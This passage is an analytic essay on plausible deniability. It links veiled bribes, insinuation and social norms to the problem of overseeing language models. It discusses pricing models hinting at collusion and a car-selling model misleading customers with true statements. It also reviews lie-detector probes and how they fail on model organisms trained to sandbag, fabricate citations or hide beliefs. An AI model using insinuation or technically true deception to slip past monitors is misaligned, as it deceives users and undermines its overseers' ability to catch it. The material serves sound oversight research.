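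The calculation treats the officers' behaviour as fixed, but officers would probably notice that drivers had changed theirs. Earlier, 100,000 remarks like Bassa's contained 99,000 offers and 1,000 innocent questions. If inspection persuaded 98% of the bribing drivers to keep quiet, 1,980 of the remaining 2,980 remarks would be offers, or about 66%. A corrupt officer who needed to be 80% certain that a remark was an offer would no longer act on it. An honest officer would also have less reason to inspect the drivers who still made the remark. If she inspected less, r would fall and hinting would become attractive again. Inspection might therefore reduce hinting to a low level without ending it.

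### Who can inspect, and what they punish

If only the corrupt officer can inspect, instead of only the honest one as assumed so far, veiled offers become more attractive. He notices every one, so p_d rises to 1, and the expected cost with half the officers honest falls from $86.50 to $84. The driver can lower it further by making a remark so vague that no honest officer would arrest him for it, such as a comment on the weather, because the corrupt officer can still find the offer in his internal states. The cost is then $75, the lowest a veiled offer can reach. Inspection would also reassure the corrupt officer that the driver was not part of a sting operation, one of the risks that Pinker and colleagues say he has to weigh. Two language models negotiating prices would be in the same position if each could read the other's activations and no regulator could read either's.

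A language model is ordinarily more likely to face the reverse situation, in which an overseer can examine its conversations whether or not the hearer was friendly. The driver's game has no overseer, since a corrupt officer tells nobody. Suppose an overseer proves the intent behind a veiled offer with probability r, whoever received it, and the speaker then bears the cost A instead of any other. If V is the cost of the veiled offer without inspection, the cost with inspection is (1−r)V + rA. When a tenth of the hearers are honest, an r of about 4% is enough to make silence cost less than a veiled offer, compared with 44% before. Even when every hearer is corrupt, 5% is enough. An open offer doesn't help the speaker here, because the overseer can see it just by reading the conversation.

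For a model, A might stand for retraining or withdrawal from use. The calculation applies only if such penalties influence what the model writes, either because it anticipates them or because its developers penalised the offers they caught during training. Otherwise, no value of r will deter the model, although an overseer could still use readings to catch it.

An overseer might also be tempted to act on a reading when the model has written nothing objectionable. For the driver, this would mean being arrested for intending to offer a bribe, even if he never offered one. If honest officers can prove a silent driver's intention with the same probability r, silence is no longer safe and costs him T + qr(A−T). A veiled offer that was cheaper than silence before inspection stays cheaper at every value of r. With half the officers honest and r equal to 1, silence costs a driver who has the intention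 $550, a veiled offer $527.50 and an open offer $525. Silence costs the most because an honest officer will arrest him whether or not he makes an offer, while a corrupt one might accept a bribe.

Punishing intent alone may discourage a speaker from forming the intention, if he has any control over that, but once he has formed it, he has no reason to keep it to himself. To deter offers, an overseer has to punish acting on an intention more severely than merely having it.

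### Whether better detection makes speakers more honest

In the driver's game, inspection exposes the speaker to a penalty much larger than anything he could gain. Economists have also studied lie detection when the listener can sometimes tell that a statement is false but does nothing to the speaker beyond disbelieving him. Min and Ederer (2025) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* that better detection can then lead to more lying. In a Bayesian persuasion model, a sender commits in advance to a policy of what to say in each circumstance, and the receiver, who knows the policy, draws the correct conclusions from each message.

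In one example, politicians always want war, and voters want it only when it is good for them. A third of possible wars are good, and voters support a war if they think it at least 50% likely to be good. Without a detector, the politicians do best by calling all the good wars and half the bad ones good. Out of 300 possible wars, they call 200 good, and 100 of those really are. A war they call good is therefore 50% likely to be good, which is just enough for voters to support it.

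Now suppose that a detector catches a quarter of the lies. If the politicians did not change their policy, it would expose 25 of their 100 lies, and voters would have more confidence in the remaining claims than they needed to support a war. The politicians can therefore lie more. They call 133 of the bad wars good, the detector exposes about 33 of these lies, and 100 get through, so voters support the same number of bad wars as they did without a detector. This remains true until the detector catches half the lies, when the politicians are calling every bad war good.

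Above that point the politicians cannot lie any more often about bad wars, and further improvements in the detector benefit the voters. The politicians still reduce this benefit by calling some good wars bad. The detector exposes many of these lies, and voters then know that the war is good. But because it misses others, voters cannot be sure that a war is bad when they are told so, and the politicians may get their war even after an honest warning.

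Min and Ederer's result depends a good deal on the assumption that senders commit to a policy. They contrast their result with that of Dziuda and Salas, who in 2018 modelled senders free to say whatever suits them at the time and found that detection reduces lying. To get a single prediction, Dziuda and Salas had to make special assumptions about what a receiver believes after an unexpected message. Min and Ederer also consider an intermediate case, in which senders keep to their announced policy only some of the time. If the politicians in the example keep to theirs one time in three, voters gain as the detector's success rate rises towards 25%, lose the whole gain at 25%, and start to benefit again only when the rate passes 50%.

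Few politicians could bind themselves to lying at a fixed rate. A language model may come closer, because its developers fix its dispositions in training and people with access can estimate them by running it many times. But this holds only if the model behaves the same way when tested.

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, finds that lie detection can produce complete honesty when the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide, even if the receiver catches fewer than half of all lies. But when senders have to make precise claims, complete honesty is possible only at certain intermediate detection rates and at 100%, so a better detector may leave the receiver worse off. If the detector is weak, senders can gain from ordinary lies. If it is strong but imperfect, some senders may lie in order to be caught, because the receiver has to act when he catches a liar, and whatever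 he does will suit some sender. At the right intermediate rates, a liar might be either believed or caught, and every sender would rather tell the truth than take that gamble. Without perfect detection, complete honesty is also impossible if the sender's preferred action differs from the receiver's by more than a quarter of the whole range of actions.

Penalties bring these models closer to the driver's game, but they do not guarantee honesty either. In Kartik's (2009) *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria he studies, the receiver can distinguish senders with little to boast of by their claims, but not those at the top, who make the same claims as one another. Senders still exaggerate, however high the penalty. Min and Ederer assume that senders do not mind being caught, and acknowledge that an aversion to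 lying would work largely against the effect they describe.

### Messages that a lie detector cannot fault

A speaker can also avoid saying anything false. Min and Ederer allow the sender to make a vague statement, such as that the war is either good or bad, which is true in every case. The detector never flags it, so even if the detector catches every lie, the sender can get the same result as he would without one. Balbuzanov reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, allowing vague messages makes complete honesty possible whenever the detection rate is high enough. The results seem to differ mainly because the senders want different things. Min and Ederer's sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, and uses vagueness to get it. Balbuzanov's sender wants the receiver to know roughly what the truth is, and disagrees with him only about how to act on it.

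The driver resembles the politicians more than he resembles Balbuzanov's sender, at least when he faces an honest officer, who has no reason to share his aim. But he wants a corrupt officer to understand him perfectly, whereas the vague politician wants all his listeners to remain uncertain. The economic models have only one kind of receiver, so they do not cover a speaker who uses the same words to inform a friend and leave an opponent without proof.

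Experiments suggest that people favor statements that are hard to fault. In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2022), participants played a repeated game in which a better-informed player could deceive the other. The deceived player could discover some lies afterwards but could never prove others. Once players had a reputation to protect, they replaced the discoverable lies with deniable ones but did not become more honest. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which people with a conflict of interest could lie outright, stay silent, claim ignorance or tell part of the truth. They preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when the evasion was a partial truth.

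Neither experiment involved a detector that could read the speaker's intentions, so they do not show that people would evade one. They do suggest that speakers respond to a detector of false statements by changing the kind of statement they make. Min and Ederer define a lie as a message that does not match the facts, and they defend this definition on the grounds that fact-checkers in practice examine the literal text and not what it implies. A detector of false statements would not help an honest officer catch the driver who asks whether there is some way to settle the ticket here, because a question cannot be false, so r would be zero however accurate the detector was.

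## Protection that remains when everyone knows what was meant

The driver in the bribery game is safe only because an honest officer cannot prove what the driver meant, so a good enough reading exposes him. Other speakers seem to be safe even though everybody present knows what they meant. In one of Berstler's examples, a professor, Lucy, glares at her long-time rival Michael in a faculty meeting and says she knows that nobody would ever dream of violating the confidentiality of these proceedings. She means that Michael has done it before. Everyone in the room may understand this, but he cannot easily object. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, from April 2026, Berstler observes that people get away with hinting at things they would not get away with saying outright. She finds this puzzling because the intent is "maximally obvious" either way.

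The argument against deniability assumes that speakers are protected because nobody can verify their intent. If Lucy's protection does not depend on anyone's ignorance, the argument fails in her case.

### Norms that forbid a response

Dinges and Zakkou hold that the standards for good evidence forbid the hearer's response, but Berstler allows other kinds of norm to forbid it. On her general definition, a speaker has deniability of a certain kind for an act, relative to a hearer and a context, if and only if a norm of that kind forbids the hearer to respond in certain ways in that context. She drops the condition that the speaker must first deny the act, because these norms apply whether or not the speaker denies it.

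The recipe covers a kind of protection only if two constraints are met. There must be a central set of cases in which the speaker wants to avoid the forbidden responses, and a central set in which speaking indirectly is a good way to avoid them. Suppose colleagues meditate together in silence every Friday, and one of them, Jamie, uses the time to air all his complaints about work. The others can't answer without breaking the silence, but Jamie does not have deniability, because the rule would protect him equally whether he hinted at his complaints or shouted them.

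American perjury law satisfies both constraints. Since the Supreme Court decided *Bronston v. United States* (1973), prosecutors can bring a perjury case only against someone who knowingly and intentionally asserted something false under oath. In Berstler's adapted version of the exchange, a prosecutor asks Bronston whether he has ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answers that his company had one there for about six months. The answer is true but implies that he never had an account himself, when in fact he had one and had used it for financial improprieties. Witnesses want to avoid perjury charges, and implying a falsehood instead of asserting it is almost always a good way to do so.

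If the prosecutor had a perfect reading of Bronston's mind, one that everybody accepted as correct, she could prove that he had meant to mislead the court. She would still have no perjury case, because what he literally said was true. The reading would help her only as a lead. Knowing that he had evaded the question, she could ask again whether he had ever held an account in his own name, and he would have to tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

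### Two tracks

Most of the norms that interest Berstler are unwritten. People often leave shared knowledge unmentioned out of politeness or discretion. A man with obvious holes in his sweater can see that his colleagues have noticed, and they can see that he has seen this, but nobody brings it up. Berstler calls the rules behind such silences non-acknowledgment norms and argues that two kinds produce deniability.

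One kind is a two-tracking norm, under which a group divides its communication into an official track, where people have to be courteous and cooperative, and an unofficial one, where they can be as resentful as they like. Roughly, direct statements belong to the official track and hints to the unofficial one. For example, when the faculty discusses a job candidate, Lucy tells Michael that of course he wouldn't like this one, implying that he is too myopic to see the candidate's appeal. Michael replies that he just doesn't share her deep appreciation for contemporary metaphysics, implying that she only wants the candidate because the candidate works in her area.

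This arrangement would collapse if people carried insults from one track to the other, so Berstler thinks it includes an anti-contamination norm. If an unofficial remark would have broken the rules of the official track, nobody speaking officially may presuppose that the speaker made it. Michael can't say that he is hurt by the suggestion that he is narrow-minded, or ask Lucy why she thinks he is so myopic. If Lucy had called him myopic outright, he could have said either of these things, as long as he stayed polite. By hinting, she keeps to the rules and also limits how he can reply.

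A perfect reading of Lucy's internal states would not help Michael, because he already knows what she meant and the norm forbids him from putting her insult on the official track. Producing the reading in the meeting would break that norm more conspicuously than saying he was hurt.

Berstler suggests that two-tracking helps groups contain conflict by ruling out shouting and cursing, making insults take more effort, and keeping the details from outsiders. A dean who overheard the exchange might notice the hostility but understand little else. With readings of both professors, she could follow the entire feud. The readings would therefore weaken one of the reasons for having the norm, even though Lucy would remain safe from Michael.

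### Open secrets

The other kind of norm keeps a group from acting on something all its members know. Suppose Uncle Henry is an alcoholic. When he arrives drunk for Thanksgiving, his relatives ignore his slurred speech and go along with his claim that he lost his job in a round of layoffs. Berstler calls a fact an open secret in a group if most members jointly believe it, if a social norm forbids them to take it for granted in dealing with one another, and if the joint belief and the norm are themselves open secrets.

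Because of this last condition, nobody can openly enforce the norm. If Clara announces at dinner that of course Henry is an alcoholic, her relatives can't reply that the family doesn't talk about that, because they would then be talking about it. By contrast, a hiring committee that has agreed to ignore where applicants got their PhDs can remind a forgetful member of the agreement.

A speaker can exploit this. In another example, it is an open secret in an office that two employees, Mark and Coraline, are having an extramarital affair. At a meeting, Mark asks how the staff could build better rapport, and Alejandro mutters that the office needs fewer extracurricular activities. A few people snicker. Mark can't call the joke unprofessional without showing that he understood it, and he could hardly have understood it without assuming that the others knew about the affair. The norm forbids him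 to admit even that there is a rumour, so he has to act as if he knows no gossip. If Alejandro had said openly that the affair was bad for rapport, Mark could have called the accusation ridiculous.

A perfect reading of Alejandro would be useless to Mark, since he could not cite it without bringing up the affair. An open secret could protect a briber in the same way. Suppose everyone in a town knows that its waiters take bribes and nobody admits it. A customer who asks whether there is any way to shorten the wait for a table is then safe even with an honest waiter. The waiter can't say that the restaurant doesn't take bribes without breaking the town's silence. This norm would stop him from objecting even if he were certain of the offer and could prove it, whereas the officer at the roadside could object with that certainty and proof.

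### Speaking without commitment

Camp also thinks that a speaker can have deniability when everyone knows what she meant, but explains it by the nature of communication. As Berstler summarises Camp's earlier account, a speaker who asserts something tries to change the hearer's beliefs and also commits herself to what she has said, so others can hold her to it. A speaker who insinuates something changes the hearer's beliefs without committing herself.

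One of Camp's examples is the private conversation in which President Trump told James Comey, then director of the FBI, that he hoped Comey could let Michael Flynn go. Comey testified to the Senate that he took this as a direction. Senator James Risch replied that Comey might have taken it that way, "but that's not what he said." Others maintained that Trump was only expressing his feelings. A perfect reading of Trump's mind would have shown whether he intended a direction, and so whether this second defense was right, but it would not have answered Risch's point about the words. On Camp's earlier account, an intention is not yet a commitment. Someone who resolves to make a promise but says nothing has not promised anything, however reliably others can read the resolution.

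Camp describes an insinuation as a "conversational hot potato" because every way of handling it is risky. If the hearer asks whether the speaker means something offensive, he has raised it himself, and the speaker can retort, "You said it, not me." A hearer can avoid this by taking the words literally and asking why they are relevant, or by insinuating something back. Comey recalled telling Trump he agreed that Flynn was a good guy, to avoid agreeing to the request. MIT News reports that Berstler, too, recommends answering a hint with a cleverer hint rather than calling it out.

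Here, a reading would let the hearer prove that the offensive idea was in the speaker's mind before he mentioned it. She could no longer pretend that he had made it up, but she might still insist that she had not committed herself to it.

In her later chapter, Camp makes liability depend on what a reasonable hearer could take the words to mean. A speaker whose remark had another, minimally cooperative interpretation would therefore stay protected even if the speaker's mind were read perfectly. Camp sets aside the intentions that speakers claim to have had, which is sensible when the mind is, in her phrase, a "black box" and speakers can say whatever suits them. *Communication and deniability* similarly observes that speakers can always claim privileged access to their past intentions, and that hearers may avoid arguing about them for this reason. Neither consideration applies to an intention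 that somebody else has verified, so one could accept Camp's account of ordinary conversation and still think that an accurate reading should count against a speaker.

### Untouchability

Dinges and Zakkou doubt that any of these speakers has a non-epistemic form of deniability. They think some, like Barbara the estate agent, have epistemic deniability after all, while others are merely untouchable, because it would be practically irrational for the hearer to respond once the speaker had denied the act. Lucy would be in this position if she controlled a grant fund that Michael desperately needed and would reject his application if he complained.

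Peet describes a similar case, which he calls implausible deniability. A powerful executive stands too close to an intern and makes a lewd remark with a wink. She knows exactly what he means, but challenging him would hurt her socially. A colleague with as much power could hold him to account for the same remark.

Dinges and Zakkou use the case of Lorna, the politician who drunkenly confessed to Ben, to show that untouchability is different from deniability. It becomes irrational for Ben to talk when her staff offer him a million dollars to keep quiet, and rational again when the press offers him five million. Dinges and Zakkou find it odd to say that Lorna has gained and then lost deniability. Berstler agrees that she hasn't, but points out that epistemic deniability can come and go just as accidentally, as it did with Ben's memory.

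Berstler's own reason is that untouchability has no systematic connection with indirect speech. Lorna confessed explicitly, and the money protects her anyway. When hinting does make retaliation unwise, it is usually because retaliating would violate a norm, so the norm explains the protection. Berstler starts from hypotheses about what certain social norms require and shows that a calculating speaker would exploit such norms. This avoids relying on intuitions about particular cases, which Dinges and Zakkou could explain away one at a time, but it makes her argument only as strong as the hypotheses. Many people will recognise two-tracking from office work. She suggests more tentatively that polite American society may also two-track bigotry, which would partly explain why people who call out an obvious insinuation like Barbara's are sometimes condemned as crass or aggressive.

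A perfect reading would help to tell these explanations apart. If Michael received one and still said nothing about Lucy's insult, her protection would not be epistemic, because he would have all the knowledge he could need. The next step would be to take the grant fund away from her. If he then spoke up, the fund was what had made her untouchable. If he remained silent, the same remark could be tried in a group that does not two-track, with its meaning kept equally obvious. On Berstler's account, Lucy would lose her protection there because the norm belonged to the faculty, whereas on Camp's earlier account she would keep it, because the words are the same and she still has not committed herself to the accusation. Nobody has carried out such an experiment, and it would be hard to do cleanly without perfect readings.

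Peet suspects that the dispute over whether untouchability counts as deniability is only about terminology. He may be right about the word, but the explanations call for different remedies. The intern is afraid of one man's power, so a company could protect her by giving her a safe way to complain. This would do little for Michael, because his colleagues' sense of propriety keeps him silent.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

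An obvious hint also feels safer than a plain statement because it does not create common knowledge. Pinker and colleagues imagine Harry inviting Sally up to see his etchings. She declines, and both know that she has turned down a sexual overture. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she was too naive to notice it, and Harry may wonder whether she thinks he was too obtuse to notice the refusal, so they can carry on as friends. If he had asked her to come up and have sex, neither could have had such doubts. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, the boy who shouts that the emperor is naked creates common knowledge. Everyone could already see it, but now everyone knows that everyone else knows, and they can challenge the emperor together.

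According to Pinker and colleagues, people have to change their relationship once they have common knowledge of something incompatible with it. If Harry propositioned Sally openly and she went on treating him as only a friend, she would be giving up her claim to be rational, resolute or honest. A hint gives Harry what Lee and Pinker call "higher-order plausible deniability", which depends on one person's uncertainty about what the other knows. Whether reading Harry's internal states would remove that uncertainty depends on who knows about the reading.

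Suppose Sally reads Harry's internal states without telling him. She learns for certain that he was propositioning her, and she may also learn whether he realised that she understood. Harry learns nothing, so there is no common knowledge and the friendship can continue. If Harry finds out about the reading but keeps this to himself, he knows that she knows, but she does not know that he has found out. There is still no common knowledge, though pretending will be harder for him. If they look at the result together, his meaning is as open as if he had said it directly, provided that each trusts the tool and can see that the other does.

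De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested how people reason about situations with the same structure but without mind reading. In their stories, two characters witnessed an event together, or one secretly learned that the other had witnessed it, or each secretly knew that the other knew. When the characters had witnessed the event together, participants were on average 88% confident that the characters knew about it, and 73% confident about a chain of six beliefs about each other's beliefs. For these stories, 63% of participants agreed that chains of any length would be justified. In the stories with one secret observer, 23% agreed, although such chains were not justified there. Some people in Sally's position might likewise behave as if Harry must know about her secret reading.

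Pinker and colleagues suggest two further reasons why an obvious hint is safer than a plain statement. First, people treat complete certainty as a natural point at which to change a relationship. A hint always leaves a little doubt, so the denial only has to be possible. A detector with a known error rate would also leave some doubt, so a 99% reliable reading of Harry might disturb his friendship with Sally less than its accuracy suggests. Second, people behave as if they had an audience, and gossips can pass on a plain statement intact, but not a hint. They could pass on a published reading of Harry's meaning just as well as a plain statement.

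The theories of common knowledge and open secrets have different implications for the Jones family. Henry slurs his words at the table in front of everybody. De Freitas and colleagues' participants inferred common knowledge from jointly witnessed events of this sort, and by Pinker and colleagues' reasoning, the family should find it hard to go on pretending. Berstler includes joint belief in her definition of an open secret, so on her account they can pretend indefinitely. The Joneses are fictional, but enough real families resemble them to suggest that common knowledge does not always force people to act. A public reading would expose Harry, but it would expose Alejandro only if it also broke the office's habit of silence.

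### Whether these norms bind an overseer

The norms Berstler describes mostly restrain people who have to go on dealing with the speaker and with one another. An overseer who checks a language model's messages is not usually one of those people. If a model hints to a competitor that the two firms should fix prices, a regulator can ask what it meant without being rude. Because Berstler defines deniability relative to a hearer and a context, the model could have it relative to the competitor but not the regulator.

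Berstler imagines a biomedical company where it is an open secret that the lab illegally dumps chemicals into a river. The executives won't even admit that there are false rumours, and the company quietly fires employees who insist on discussing the matter, citing poor performance. Suppose, similarly, that a firm's managers all know that its pricing model hints at collusion, but don't mention it because they like the profits. An overseer on the firm's staff could read the model's internal states perfectly and still be unable to raise the matter. An outside inspector could raise it, but only if somebody gave her access to those states.

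Common knowledge matters less to an overseer who can act alone. If she has the authority to suspend the model, she can do so based on a secret reading. A board of directors has to act together, and a director who has seen the reading privately may hesitate to be the first to propose withdrawing a profitable product. Presenting the reading at a meeting they all attend would remove some of that hesitation, much as the boy's shout did for the crowd. But even a published reading of the model would not prove that the competitor took the hint, so he could still deny having understood it.

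An overseer may also be bound by the rules of her own institution. Berstler says that Dinges and Zakkou themselves briefly endorse a kind of legal deniability that depends on which evidence a court will admit. If a court or a company's disciplinary procedure excluded readings of a model's internal states, everyone involved could know what the model had meant and still be unable to rely on that knowledge. A company might have good reasons for such a rule, such as distrust of the tool or reluctance to penalise intentions that the model never acted on.

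The institution's definition of misconduct can matter even more than its rules of evidence. Suppose a customer asks a model that sells used cars whether a particular car has ever been in an accident. The model has repair records showing that it has, and replies that the previous owner never mentioned one, which is true. Whether a perfect reading would make any difference depends on the rule that the overseer applies:

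| What the rule forbids | Does the reply break it? | What a perfect reading of the model's intent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly making false statements | No, because the reply is true | Nothing |
| Replies that would mislead a reasonable customer | Yes | Nothing, because the words and the facts are enough |
| Trying to create a false belief | Only if the model meant to mislead | Proof of whether it did |

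A rule that forbids only false statements protects the model for the same reason that perjury law protected Bronston. Its advantage is that an overseer can often apply it by comparing a sentence with the facts. But a model trained under it could learn to mislead customers using only true sentences, and the overseer would have no grounds to object under the rule, even with better tools for reading the model's intentions.

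### What developers' written rules forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted broader rules for their language models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have, Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude should also generally avoid being deliberately vague, but it may openly decline to answer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, instructed them by default not to mislead users, whether by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding.

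The reply about the car would violate both documents if the model intended the customer to draw the wrong conclusion. So would an answer like Bronston's if a model gave it to a user. The rules cover what a model does intentionally or deliberately, so its internal states are relevant to whether it has broken them, whereas Bronston's intent to mislead was not relevant to perjury. The rules are therefore stricter than perjury law, but also harder to enforce without reading those states.

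A rule against deception does not necessarily cover a veiled bribe. A driver who hints at a bribe wants a corrupt officer to believe, correctly, that he will pay. The hint is not false either, so a model that made it on his behalf might not be deceiving the officer. Anthropic's guidance against deliberate vagueness comes closer to forbidding the hint, but an overseer would need a separate rule against bribery to deal with it properly.

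If the officer objects, however, and the model answers that it only wanted to pay the fine, it has lied, which even the narrowest rule against false statements forbids. A model that obeyed the rule could refuse to say what it had meant, but it could not use the excuse that makes the driver's hint worth the risk.

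## Reading beliefs: why a lie detector can miss an insinuation

Researchers have built several lie detectors that an overseer could use to check a model's excuse, such as its claim that it only wanted to pay the fine. She would rather check the hint itself and catch the model before anyone has to challenge it. But a hint need not contain a lie, so even a perfect lie detector might miss it.

### What counts as a lie

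To lie is to assert something you believe is false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trace this definition to the philosopher Don Fallis in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. It depends on the speaker's beliefs, whereas Min and Ederer's definition depends on the facts. A salesman who wrongly thinks a car has never been in an accident, and says so, is lying by Min and Ederer's definition but only mistaken by Fallis's. Fallis's definition also doesn't require an intent to deceive, although everyday usage typically does, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute.

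In Lee and Pinker's example, a speaker threatens a jury foreman by mentioning the foreman's wife and children, and he may believe everything he says. He probably also believes what he is hinting, that the family will suffer if the jury convicts, because he means to carry out the threat. A perfect lie detector would not flag the remark, even if it could somehow check implicatures too.

The model that sells used cars tells a customer that the previous owner never mentioned an accident. The model believes this, but it wants him to conclude that there was no accident, which it does not believe. A detector would catch this only if it could check implicatures as well as assertions.

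| Remark | What the speaker asserts | Does the speaker believe it? | What the speaker hints | Does the speaker believe that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the foreman | He has a family and will do the right thing | Probably | His family will suffer if the jury convicts | Probably |
| Driver's question about settling the ticket | Nothing | Does not apply | He will pay the officer | Yes |
| Reply about the car | The previous owner never mentioned an accident | Yes | There was no accident | No |
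| Driver's denial | He only wanted to pay the fine | No | Nothing further | Does not apply |

Only the denial is a lie, so to catch the other speakers with a lie detector, an overseer would have to ask what they had meant and test their answers. A speaker who declined to answer would give her nothing to test.

### Three ways to mislead

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception as producing outputs that systematically create or maintain false beliefs in recipients. They distinguish three forms. The car model would be fabricating if it said that the car had never been in an accident. It would be omitting if it described the car's condition at length and left out the accident. Its actual reply is what they call pragmatic distortion, which misleads people with true statements through framing, selective emphasis or implicature.

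Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that all 50 test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, though none makes it the main subject. One has a category for misdirection in a social deduction game, another covers models that go along with a user's view of a situation, and the third covers unethical persuasion. Part of the reason is that omission and distortion are hard to test. Researchers have to specify what the model should have said to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for distortion.

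Shi and colleagues suspect that a strategically deceptive system might prefer statements that are true but misleading, because these are the hardest to detect and penalise. People in the market experiment described earlier did something similar when they replaced lies that could be discovered with lies they could deny. A veiled bribe or threat fits none of the three categories, because the hearer ends up with a true belief about what the speaker wants. A detector could therefore score perfectly on every deception benchmark and still be irrelevant to the driver's question to the officer.

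### How a probe learns to detect lies

One widely used lie detector is the Apollo probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. To train it, researchers give a model a list of factual statements with two different sets of instructions. One set tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive. They record the model's activations as it processes the statements, and label each recording with the instructions that produced it. The probe then learns how much weight to give each activation so as to tell the two groups apart. If h is the list of activations at one layer, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is:

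p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. For a new answer, the probe scores each word or word fragment and averages the scores. Researchers must then choose a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues set it so that the probe flagged 1% of a collection of ordinary answers to everyday instructions.

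They measured accuracy in two ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5, while a detector that flags 70% of lies and 1% of honest answers gets (0.70 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.85. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold for flagging, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means that the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

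The threshold can matter as much as the probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual words pooled from all the ordinary answers, although the described method used one average score per answer. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. Since only the threshold changed, the original must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary answers.

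### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on 31 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Besides the Apollo probe, they tested their own probe, Did-You-Lie. After the model has answered, they ask it whether it lied in its last message, and the probe scores the activations at its yes or no. Another detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes on each. The fourth is a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including the chain of thought but not the model's internal states, and rates its confidence that the model has lied.

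The test used trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under neutral instructions, which is evidence that it knew the answers. The researchers then gave the models other instructions that led them to lie, for example by pressuring them, assigning them a role or telling them to lie. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

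These models lied because their instructions led them to. An overseer would be more worried about a model that lied because its training had given it something to hide. To test this case, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can try out detection tools on them. One kind fabricates citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions written in English, and another believes that the user is a woman but doesn't say so. Each reasons about its secret in its chain of thought and denies it in its answer if asked.

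The three detectors that do not read the chain of thought did much worse on these models than on prompted lies by the models these were built from. The table gives the medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on model organisms | AUROC on prompted lies | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
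| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the Apollo probe still had a false positive rate of 1% on these models, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about one lie in twenty. Its AUROC fell less, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place. An overseer could move the threshold if she had known lies from the model she was checking, but she usually won't have any.

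The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it. To check that the model organisms held their hidden beliefs, the researchers threw out every response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief, so the judge was reading chains of thought selected for being revealing. The researchers also did not tell the models to keep incriminating thoughts out of their chain of thought. The judge did much worse on some older models that do not reason at length before answering. On Llama 3.3 70B, for example, its balanced accuracy on prompted lies was only 0.53.

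To find out why the other detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary model to keep the secret about the user's gender, instead of training it to. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on this version, so the training seems to have weakened the probe. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored at or near chance, so they failed on this kind of lie whether it came from instructions or from training.

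Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. They think it plausible that detectors could still help alongside other tools, even if they detect misbehaviour in general and not lying specifically. A detector of misbehaviour in general might flag an insinuation that a perfect lie detector would pass, though the study did not test this. One of its model organisms has a hidden behaviour that is a kind of indirectness, since the model subtly presents itself as better than its competitors. But the researchers tested whether the detectors could catch the model denying this behaviour, not whether they could catch the behaviour itself.

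The Did-You-Lie probe's question would also be the wrong one for an insinuating model. If a customer asked the car model whether it had lied, it could truthfully say no. When Cooney and colleagues asked instead whether the answer had been honest or truthful, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79. None of the questions was about what the model had wanted its hearer to think.

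Asking a model directly about its conduct can also produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four of the hidden behaviours, which it had not been trained to have, and it admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An overseer who asked a model like Llama whether it had been hinting at something could not rely on either answer.

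### Knowing what the model believed

To count a false statement as a lie, we have to know that the speaker believed otherwise. A model trained to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may have learned to produce the words without any sense of saying something false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. This makes both the good and the bad results of earlier lie detectors hard to interpret.

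The researchers checked whether the hidden beliefs of their own models affected tasks outside the training data. They asked a model that was supposed to believe the user was a woman to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. The French verb in this sentence marks the speaker's gender, and the model used the feminine form. In such tests, the models that kept a secret about gender acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs were real, though a model that acts on a belief in 60% of cases might not have had it in mind on a particular occasion.

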